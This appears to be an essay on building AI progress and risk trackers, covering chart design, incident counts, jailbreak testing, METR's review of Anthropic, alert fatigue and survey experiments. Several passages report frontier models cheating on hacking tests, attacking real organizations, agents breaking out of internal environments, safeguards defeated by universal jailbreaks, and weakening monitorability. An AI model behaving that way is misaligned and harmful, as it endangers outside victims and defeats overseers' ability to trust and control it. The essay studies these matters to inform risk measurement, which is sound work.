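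An AI tracker could show whether the best model at each date can finish a task. A single task would switch from no to yes and normally stay there, so a gradual improvement would look like one leap. A set of tasks that take people 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on would avoid this. If the time horizon doubled every four months, one more task would switch to yes about every four months. The tracker's designers would have to choose the tasks in advance, since otherwise they could pick ones that had just switched. They would also need a rule for what counts as a yes, such as four successes in five attempts, because a model may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

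### Choosing axes, labels and examples for AI

Writers on AI often assume that exponential growth bias affects how people see AI progress. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that society and policymakers may underestimate how fast and disruptive the change will be. Fox suggests that AI's future could arrive faster than people intuitively expect. Both claims are plausible, but neither work tests the idea on readers.

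Testing it with an AI chart would take more care than with a disease or a number series. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would continue unchecked. A reader who predicts seven hours instead of 64 from an AI chart may have misjudged the compounding, or may expect progress to slow. Researchers would need to ask readers separately what the trend implies and whether they expect it to last.

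Based on the experiments so far, the main AI chart should have a logarithmic axis, because its readers mostly want to compare distant years and see where the trend is going. A smaller linear chart beside it would show how much the latest models have added. Romano and colleagues recommend a linear chart alone or both charts together. They considered testing the pair but chose to put more people in each of their two groups, so the benefit of showing both remains untested.

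Frequent axis labels can prevent much of the misreading. If the axis is labeled only at 100 and 1,000, someone who reads it as linear will take the midpoint for 550 when it is 316, an error of 74%. With labels at every doubling, the same person will read the midpoint between 32 and 64 as 48 when it is about 45, an error of 6%. Printing the values next to a few well-known models would also help. So would a small table, because Wagenaar's earlier experiments found that people extrapolate better from tables than from graphs.

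The label should also name the quantity that is growing. O'Neill and colleagues project from METR's data that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. They projected the length of task a model can complete with 80% success, and nobody knows whether a task 5,000 times as long requires 5,000 times the capability.

A caption for the chart in the opening example could read, "Task length has doubled every four months, from 1 hour to 64 in two years. If this continues, it will reach a working month (167 hours) in five and a half months." It gives readers the doubling time, two values they can check and a forecast date, which the "if" leaves them free to doubt.

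Before publishing, a tracker could show each of two versions of the chart to 100 people and ask them to read one value, compare two periods and extend the trend. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found large differences with fewer than 100 students in total, so even a small test would probably catch a badly misleading design.

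## Recording danger as well as capability

A chart of the time horizon shows how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Danger also depends on who uses a model, which systems it can reach, whether it does things nobody asked for, and how easily people can get around its safeguards. A tracker meant to inform judgments of danger therefore needs risk indicators, which measure harm, dangerous behavior or weak safeguards.

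### The same capability with more or less risk

If 1,000 people try to use a model for a cyberattack, the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 times the share who get past the safeguards, times the chance that the model's help makes an attack succeed. In the table, a new model's help is twice as likely to lead to success as the old one's. The company either strengthens the safeguards or publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which lets anyone run the model and remove the safeguards.

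| | Old model | New model, stronger safeguards | New model, published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who get past the safeguards | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Chance that the help leads to success | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Expected successful attacks | 10 | 2 | 40 |

Capability doubles in both cases, but attacks fall by 80% in one and quadruple in the other.

These numbers are invented, but both cases have real counterparts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. With one model, they needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological weapons and similar misuse. With a model released six months later, they needed more than seven hours.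 Models were getting steadily better at biology during this period, so the later model was probably both more skilled at biology and better protected against misuse of that skill.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer to the last column. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the leading ones matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Closed models were also improving, so attackers were getting stronger models without effective safeguards, and with less delay.

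A capability score is a poor guide to the strength of a model's safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

A model that can do something dangerous also may not do it. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself.

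In 2026, however, models misbehaved in other ways. All five frontier models that the institute tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organizations during the institute's tests. Agents at both companies also hacked into other firms from supposedly secure internal environments, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

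Such findings are hard to turn into a time series. "Five out of five models cheated" is already at the maximum, so a later test could only show improvement or no change. The share of attempts in which each model cheats could show change in either direction. Recording whether anyone could catch the misconduct would also help. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

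### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, mostly drawn from journalism and academic work, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough to include the case. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The annual total was below 100 until 2022.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news reports in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. That average is equivalent to about 3,900 a year, 11 times the other database's total for 2025. Both counts are rising sharply, but they depend on news coverage, so they will rise if journalists write more about AI, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

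The database's coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent cases. Its editors work slowly and keep adding incidents to past years, so a reader who takes the 2024 figure from an old report and the 2025 figure from a new one could get the wrong growth rate. Anyone charting the series should take all the years from one download and state its date.

Neither count is adjusted for how much people use AI. The database's total rose by 55% in 2025, but if people used AI twice as much that year, incidents per use fell by 22%. The totals also count every incident equally, however many people it affected. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include a chatbot that praised Hitler to users of a social network and fake websites that took money from customers of a bankrupt fabric retailer, and each counts as one incident.

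A survey of companies by McKinsey and the AI Index does have a denominator, and it shows much less change. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which Stanford HAI emphasizes, but the shares with one or two and with ten or more both fell. If we take the middle of each range, and 12 for "ten or more", they averaged about 4.3 incidents in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. The survey leaves out China, and it would miss most harm to people outside the companies, such as victims of fraud. Still, it is a reason to doubt that AI became 55% more harmful in a year.

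### Safety results that companies choose to publish

The AI Index's chapter on responsible AI also compares which test results developers publish. Almost all the leading developers report scores on the same well-known capability benchmarks, but the chapter's table of safety, fairness and security benchmarks is mostly empty. Of the seven models in the table, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these benchmarks.

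AI companies mostly run their own safety tests and seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. As a result, there are too few shared safety scores to link old and new tests the way Epoch AI does for capability. Independent testers have not supplied enough of these scores either, partly because some qualities, such as fairness, are hard to score the same way in every setting. A fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may make no sense in a hospital.

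Even where a safety series exists, a change in the models it covers can make its results hard to compare across years. One leaderboard measures how often models add false information when they summarize a document. The top models had rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the 2025 AI Index and 1.8% to 5.4% in the 2026 edition. The two editions cover different models, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models got worse.

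The chapter also counts research papers on responsible AI at six conferences, a measure of attention to risk. The count rose 19% in 2025 to 1,521, but at the four general AI conferences such papers made up about 8% of all papers, roughly the same share as in 2019.

### The AI Security Institute's trend reports

The AI Security Institute has reported on dangerous capabilities and safeguards side by side, so its work is the closest thing to a risk tracker. Its first trends report came out on December 18, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The best models completed half of the hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, up from about 9% in late 2023. The length of hacking tasks they could complete was doubling at least every eight months, and in 2026 the institute reported that the doubling had sped up.

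One of the institute's experiments comes closer to measuring risk than a test score does, because it compares what people can do with and without AI. The institute asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet. A feasible plan is still far from a weapon, because a novice would have to carry it out in a laboratory.

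The institute chooses the models, tasks and attackers, and it keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to prevent misuse. It also withholds the names of many models. These precautions are sensible, but they stop outsiders from repeating the tests or checking whether next year's tasks are equally hard.

Its best-known safeguard figure compares only two models, but can easily be mistaken for a trend. On biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, one model took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the other seven hours, about 40 times as long. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", though it added that protection varies across companies. The report itself warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the model and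 the type of misuse. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Time to jailbreak also depends on the attackers. If they become twice as fast, an unchanged safeguard will appear half as strong. Testing an old model again would reveal this, but companies keep patching their safeguards, so the original version may no longer exist. A successful jailbreak also doesn't always mean danger. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The institute plans regular editions of the report, so keeping a few tasks and attack methods fixed from the start would make later comparisons easier.

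### Grading companies and their safeguards

Published grades turn a company's practices into a score based on criteria the grader chooses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose criteria became stricter in 2025, grades only what companies disclose, so a company could score well by openly describing weak safeguards.

The research organization FAR.AI grades safeguards by what it would cost an attacker to defeat them. It tried to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI defeated the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not defeat those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

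The dollar cost of an attack is easier to compare over time than a letter grade, though it can fall just because computing gets cheaper or attack methods spread. If testers fail to break a model, the exact cost of breaking it is unknown, so a chart should show it as "more than" whatever they spent. The most useful line on the chart would track the cheapest successful attack on any model capable enough to be dangerous. Attackers can choose their model, so an average across companies would hide the weakest one.

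FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up of defenses that some developers already use. If it raises the standard as those defenses improve, a company could go from passing to failing without changing anything. That may put useful pressure on companies, but a long-run record would also need to show how each company does against the original standard.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Unlike a tracker, METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is a single, in-depth study of one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

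METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

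METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Its redactions covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They took out intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would probably need to check the 80% figure. Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is plausible, and publishing the evidence might increase risk, but only METR and Anthropic can judge whether each cut was necessary. METR secured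 the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. That split would have been a good risk indicator, especially if other companies published theirs.

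METR judged the speed of AI progress separately from its danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had access but did not simply endorse the company's account. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it relied on provided little evidence.

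METR may eventually turn such inspections into a series. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR would need to keep the same baseline, which is currently March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani use a simpler comparison, describing the pace as twice that of a year earlier. If Anthropic continued at the new pace through 2027, a comparison with the previous year would show no acceleration, while METR's original baseline would still show a doubling. Anthropic would also have to leave the same figures unredacted each time.

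### Early warning or distraction?

The main argument for watching capability is that harm data arrive late. The AI Index published its 2025 incident count in April 2026, up to 15 months after the incidents happened. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows almost fourfold in 15 months. For an engineered pandemic, a warning based on harm data would come too late. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious people can use it. Defenders can use capability tests to learn when that period starts. Open-weight models are taking less time to catch up, which suggests that the period is getting shorter.

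Warnings based on capability will sometimes come when the danger is still low. METR's view of the July models is an example. This is not a failure of the threshold, since an early warning has to come before the harm. But if people take every such warning to mean that AI is already dangerous, they may stop believing the warnings.

The counterargument is that many existing harms don't require a frontier model. In China, scammers used fake videos of the actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him, and some sent money. Stanford HAI also cites a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion app, which found harms ranging from harassment to privacy violations. It notes that most AI safety frameworks don't cover harm of this kind. In the AI Security Institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used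 AI for emotional purposes in the past year. A chart of how long a programming task AI can finish doesn't measure whether that use is good for them.

It is less clear whether the charts draw attention away from these harms. Public evaluators concentrate on reasoning, programming and mathematics, but these are easier to score than fairness or emotional harm, so evaluators might favor them even without the charts.

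The case for early warning is strongest where lack of skill stops people from doing harm, as in advanced hacking or biological weapons. For these, a tracker could plot the relevant skill next to the cost of the cheapest jailbreak and the number of months open-weight models take to catch up. For scams and companion apps, where existing models are good enough to cause harm, money lost per person and surveys of users would be much better measures than another capability score.

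## Publishing updates without readers tuning them out

A monthly chart might get readers used to AI progress instead of reminding them of it. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, each monthly update will show a rise of about 21%, and someone who has seen ten new records has little reason to look at the eleventh.

### Why people stop responding

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. In laboratory experiments, according to *Learning in Plants*, it usually sets in faster when the signal is frequent or weak, and the response usually returns after a long pause or a strong, unfamiliar signal. The standard definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. An experiment in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* ruled out tiredness by changing the signal. Rats could turn on a light at the front of a chamber,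 and they did so less and less over half an hour. When the same action turned on a light at the rear instead, they became more active than they had been at the start, so tiredness had not caused the decline.

People can also tire of acting on a warning they still believe. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* measured this kind of fatigue in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, and counted being tired of keeping informed as part of it. People with more fatigue said they followed health advice less. AI charts rarely come with advice to act on, so their readers are more likely to tire of keeping up than of taking precautions.

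Readers may also ignore updates because they no longer trust the publisher, or because they have correctly learned that the updates contain little news. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast. A resident who ignores it may barely notice the noise anymore, be tired of getting up, think the alarm is faulty, or have learned that it means toast. Changing the sound would help only if the resident had stopped noticing the old one.

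### COVID-19 dashboards

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people followed charts of a changing risk. Johns Hopkins University put its map of cases online on January 22, 2020, and the map had 140 million views by mid-February, according to *Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19*.

Health officials in South Africa's Western Cape province studied a year of visits to their own COVID-19 dashboard. *Evaluation of a public COVID-19 dashboard in the Western Cape, South Africa* (Ismail, Morden and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 13,903 views a day in the first two weeks and 8,950 in the rest of the first wave. The median fell to 3,469 between waves, rose to 4,779 in the second wave and fell to 3,140 afterwards. The busiest day of the second wave, with 10,984 views, came at the peak of cases in January 2021.

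People evidently came back when the danger rose, so they had not tuned out completely. But the median view count was 47% lower in the second wave than in the first, and the counts don't show why. Some people may have grown used to the numbers, while others may have found them elsewhere or already decided what precautions to take. In a pop-up survey on the dashboard a year after its launch, 76.4% of 794 users said the dashboard had influenced their plans and behavior, but the survey missed everyone who had stopped looking.

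### Cases, deaths and behavior

In *Prolonged exposure weakens risk perception and behavioral mobility response*, Stechemesser, Kotz and colleagues (2023) compared the number of reported cases with people's behavior in 113 cities in eight countries from April 2020 to March 2021, before most people could get a vaccine. They measured attention by Google searches about the virus and travel by requests for directions in Apple Maps, and they controlled for the strictness of government rules.

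One more weekly case per 100,000 people raised search interest by 0.33 percentage points in the first phase of the pandemic but by only 0.06 points in the later phase, a drop of 82%. A given level of search interest also went with a smaller reduction in travel in the later phase. In Brazil and Sweden, however, search interest responded more strongly to cases in the later phase.

This is consistent with habituation, but the danger implied by each reported case had probably changed too. Testing had expanded, so each reported case represented fewer infections. People also knew more about the virus and had less to look up.

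In Japan, people's response to rising COVID-19 cases weakened and then partly recovered. *Unravelling habituation for COVID-19-related information* (Fukui, 2024) used data from 47 prefectures to estimate how much people cut their visits to shops and entertainment venues when cases rose. For the same growth in cases, the reduction was 65% as large in the second wave as in the first, and 27% as large in the third. It rose to 46% in the fourth wave, when new variants were spreading. Prefecture-level data can't show whether the variants restored people's attention because they were new, as the rear light did with the rats, or whether people judged them to be more dangerous.

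Japan's four state-of-emergency declarations reduced visits by 3.48, 0.27, 1.21 and 0.56 percentage points. Fukui thinks the effects differed because the government asked for different things each time, not because people habituated.

Surveys in Hong Kong make it easier to tell whether people stopped paying attention or found it too hard to keep acting. Between March and December 2020, people kept up their personal hygiene but did much less social distancing, even as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, according to *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors*. If they had stopped noticing the numbers, both habits would probably have weakened, whereas staying away from friends is much harder to keep up than washing hands.

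People do not inevitably tune out a long-running danger, as some American evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic shows. *Private Choices in Public Health* covers 1,206 US counties and measures how mobility responded to local deaths, which depend less on testing than cases do. One more death per 10,000 residents reduced mobility by 3.1% early in the pandemic and by 7.8% later, as people learned how the virus spread. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, argue that Americans changed their behavior more, and for longer, than modelers had expected from experience with influenza.

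### When the numbers get too big to feel

Dyer and Kolic (2020), in *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, analyzed about 19 million posts from 12 countries between March and June 2020. Users wrote more and more about death, but with fewer emotional words. Dyer and Kolic connect this with psychophysical numbing, in which people become more indifferent as the number of victims grows. They found that attention to deaths followed the same kinds of curve that psychologists use for brightness or loudness. One of these is a power law:

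perceived size = constant × (actual number)^β

Dyer and Kolic cite an earlier study of how people perceive war deaths, which put the exponent β at 0.32. Ten times as many deaths would then seem only about twice as bad (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1). Unlike habituation, this would affect even someone seeing the numbers for the first time, so spacing out the updates would not help.

The other curve is logarithmic, so every doubling feels like a step of the same size. If people perceive AI progress this way, steady exponential growth will feel like progress at a constant pace, however large the numbers become. This research did not test that with AI.

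In *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021) tried to observe habituation to news more directly. They compared the share of anxious words in 1,465 news articles with the share in the posts that linked to them, and concluded that articles became less able to cause anxiety as deaths rose. Their tables give little support for this. Posts became less likely to contain anxious words at higher death tolls, but the six estimates of how the link between articles and posts changed were all statistically insignificant, and two pointed toward a stronger link. The cumulative death toll also only rises, so the study could not separate the effect of more deaths from the effect of time passing.

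Individuals do describe tuning out. In *Experiences of Online COVID-19 Information Acquisition among Persons with Type 2 Diabetes*, one person says of the death rates, "You end up getting blind to it."

Researchers can separate the effect of the danger from the effect of repeated updates by running an experiment with invented data. In *Interpreting time-series COVID data*, 551 people in the United States and Canada watched a simulated chart grow one week at a time for nine weeks, and after each week they rated how concerned they would be. A second group that saw only the finished chart would show how much the repetition itself mattered. The same design would work for an AI chart.

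### Terror alerts and the Doomsday Clock

In March 2002 the US government introduced a color-coded scale of terrorist threat, from green (low) to red (severe), and kept it until 2011. Schneier, in *Do Terror Alerts Work?*, counted about a dozen alerts in just over two years and complained that they were vague. The Department of Homeland Security sent its warnings to states, companies and the public, but recommended protective measures only for federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*. Ordinary people therefore had no instructions to follow when the level rose to orange.

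Shapiro and Cohen (2007), in *Color Bind*, blame the system's failure on a lack of trust. The federal government couldn't order states and companies to act, so it had to convince them. It could have shared the information behind each alert or earned enough trust that they would take its word, but it did neither. More and more people thought politicians were manipulating the alerts, and the system had no way to regain their trust.

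Blanton reports a Fox News poll taken after the government had raised the alert level from yellow to orange four times. In the poll, 49% of Americans thought most people ignored the alerts, and 35% thought the level had gone up and down too often, yet 48% believed the system had prevented an attack. The 49% figure is weak evidence that people ignored the alerts, because it measures what respondents thought other people did. When an alert passes without an attack, the public can't tell whether it was a false alarm or a success, so people can't learn from experience how much the alerts are worth. Researchers can't easily tell either, because they can't see the true level of danger.

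The Doomsday Clock has run much longer. It shows how close experts at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* think humanity is to catastrophe, represented as midnight. By January 2025 they had moved it forward 18 times and back 8, and the changes became annual only in 2016, according to Roar News. In January 2026 they moved it from 89 seconds before midnight to 85.

The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that the Clock gets journalists to write articles but has never produced "public outcry and radical change." DT Next's *Mobilising fear* argues that constant talk of apocalypse may dull people's sense of risk. The Clock's history can't test that opinion, because experts set the hands by their own judgment and there is no separate measure of danger to compare with the public's response. The scale has also nearly run out, and a four-second move is hard to get excited about even for people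 who are paying full attention.

Psychiatric Times' *It Is 85 Seconds to a Midnight Global Catastrophe* (2026) mentions studies in which the Doomsday Clock's settings correlated with deaths from suicide, substance disorders and accidents. If the Clock caused any of those deaths, that would show people were still paying attention to it. But any two series that drift over decades are likely to correlate, even if neither affects the other.

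### When getting used to AI is correct

People who have become calmer about AI may have learned from experience. If earlier advances brought less disruption than they feared, they should expect less disruption from the next one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. On this view, a tenfold increase in time horizon is no reason to expect tenfold disruption, and a reader who is unmoved by the chart may be right about the near future.

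A calculation shows how much a quiet period should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks two views are equally likely. On the alarming view, each doubling of the time horizon has a 30% chance of causing serious disruption, and on the calm view it has a 5% chance. Six doublings without serious disruption have a probability of 12% on the alarming view and 74% on the calm one, so after seeing them the reader should lower the probability of the alarming view from 50% to 14%.

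The result depends on what the alarming view predicts. If it predicts serious disruption only once agents can do a month's work alone, doublings below that level without such disruption are no evidence against it. The period also hasn't been entirely uneventful, since AI agents hacked into real organizations in 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to test it regularly on long, messy tasks, partly to get early warning of its effects. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who came to agree with them out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood the argument. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", and don't use the word to mean mundane or predictable.

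To find out why its readers are calm, a tracker's publisher could ask them what AI could do two years ago and what happened as a result. Readers who are calm because they have learned from experience should remember both, while those who have come to see the progress as normal will probably overestimate what the old models could do.

### How often to publish

The table compares four ways of publishing, assuming that the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

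| Way of publishing | Growth the reader sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chart | 21% | Untested. In the laboratory, frequent and weak signals cause the fastest habituation |
| Update at each major model release | Varies | Untested. Japan's response to new variants suggests that novelty may help |
| Fixed annual report | Tenfold | Untested. The Doomsday Clock is annual, but nobody can compare it with a monthly version |
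| Comparison with two years earlier | Hundredfold | Untested as a way to prevent habituation |

Monthly charts are the hardest to justify. A monthly rise of 21% is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's recent estimates, so readers would often see random variation presented as news. An annual report would show a much larger change, but an official who relied on it could be using a figure that was too low by a factor of ten.

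A tracker can avoid this choice by updating its data separately from its public announcements. Specialists need new figures as soon as they exist, and visitors to the Western Cape's dashboard came back when they had a reason to. The public could get a message only when the time horizon had quadrupled, about every seven months at the current pace. If progress slowed, the messages would become rarer, and readers might think the tracker was being neglected. Publishing an annual report regardless would prevent that, and reporting slowdowns as prominently as new highs should also help keep readers' trust.

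Each message should include a reminder of what was normal two years earlier. For example, the best agents could finish tasks of about an hour in early 2025 and of about a working week in late 2026. Most readers lived through both dates, but the way people judge what weather is normal suggests that they won't make the comparison unprompted. The examples could change each time, perhaps using events such as the first completion of a well-known task, while the underlying series stays the same. Varying the examples has limits, though. *Learning in Plants* notes that even a novel signal stops reviving a faded response if it keeps coming.

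The publisher of any tracker with a large mailing list could test these suggestions by randomly assigning subscribers to monthly, release-based or annual messages for two years, then sending everyone the same message in an unfamiliar format. If the monthly subscribers had stopped opening their messages but opened this one, habituation would be the likely cause. If they ignored it too, the publisher should ask whether they were tired of the subject, distrusted the tracker or had decided that the news didn't matter.

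## Testing whether information about AI progress changes public beliefs

An experiment on how often to send out a chart rests on the assumption that the chart affects people the first time they see it. To test that, researchers would randomly assign people to see a real tracker chart or a control, ask everyone about the pace of AI, its dangers and what governments should do, and ask again weeks later. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest studies tested forecasts, political speeches, headlines, arguments and one chart about the automation of tax work.

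### The missing experiment

Before showing participants any charts, the researchers should ask them how long a task the best AI agents could finish two years ago and how long a task they can finish now. One group would then see a chart of METR's time horizons since 2019. A second would see only the latest few months of the same series, and a control group would see a similar chart about something unrelated. The first two groups both learn that AI is improving, but only the first learns how much it has improved since 2019, so comparing them tests whether the longer record works as a reference point.

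After people see the chart, the survey should measure three outcomes separately: beliefs about the speed of progress, worry, and support for policy. The questions about speed should ask what people think older models could do and when they expect future advances, while worry can be a simple rating. The measure of policy support should include something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator, because ticking a box takes almost none. Some weeks later, the researchers would repeat the questions without showing the chart again. If they could wait for the next frontier model, they could also check whether people who had seen the long-run record were less likely to dismiss the new model as unimportant.

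The effects may be small, so the study would need about 1,570 people per group still answering in the last round to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. With a difference that small, a random person from the chart group would be more worried than one from the control group about 53% of the time.

Researchers could add a cheaper version of this test to an existing survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked about 1,300 US adults the same core questions in each of two rounds, in February–March and June–July 2026. Researchers could show a chart of AI progress to half the respondents in one such round, though with groups of 660 they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 standard deviations or more.

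*Anticipating AI*, a trial registered by Fossett and colleagues (2026), may come closer than anything published so far to testing whether information about AI progress changes public beliefs. Its subtitle mentions beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, so its results may be more informative about what people choose to study than about policy. The public entry hides the treatment, the outcomes and the sample size so that participants can't find them. The trial was due to end on September 30, 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

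Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a study of 1,500 people, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, for June 2026. Its videos explain how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, but they contain no record of AI progress. Bottan and Preuss have not posted results.

### Forecasts of mass job loss

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to read one of three short texts. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The texts gave different dates for job losses from "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, retraining and limits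 on automation.

Earlier forecast dates generally did not make people more concerned or more supportive of any of these policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Together, the three forecast groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that people who read the texts expected automation slightly sooner. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

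Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. It was closer to expert opinion at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible participants found the forecasts, and chance could explain the result just as well. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With groups that size, if all three forecasts had raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation, each would have had only about a 42% chance of reaching statistical significance, so it would be unremarkable for just one of them to do so.

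The small change in expected dates also limits what we can learn about trackers from this result. The experiment shows that telling people AI will arrive soon has little effect. Since most participants didn't come to believe this, it can't show what would happen if people did.

### A chart that did change beliefs

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) had more success changing beliefs. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they surveyed German tax advisers, most of them self-employed, and analyzed 1,736 responses. The advisers first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Then some of them saw an animated chart comparing their guesses with figures from a government research institute. The institute's figures were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. For each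 occupation, at least 89% of respondents had guessed too low.

Advisers who saw all four comparisons raised their estimates by an average of 13 points for clerks, 12 for assistants and 9 each for advisers and auditors. People shown figures for only two of the occupations also raised their estimates for the other two. The control group, who saw only their own guesses, hardly changed their estimates. Everyone gave the new estimates soon after seeing the chart, so some of the change may have been short-lived.

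Plans to hire and fire did not change, and neither did the number of vacancies the firms advertised. However, the advisers expected higher revenue and profit, and they reported more plans to train staff and adopt AI. Because the belief did change here, this is stronger evidence than Menon and Zhang's that a belief about AI can change without changing the decision one might expect to follow from it. Still, an employer who is short of clerks has more to consider than what a computer could do in principle.

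Managers reacted differently to evidence that AI displaces workers. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos. The video on displacement reduced their intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations and their staffing intentions by 0.2. The video on productivity gains had no significant average effect, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI. Only 13% had expected it to displace labor.

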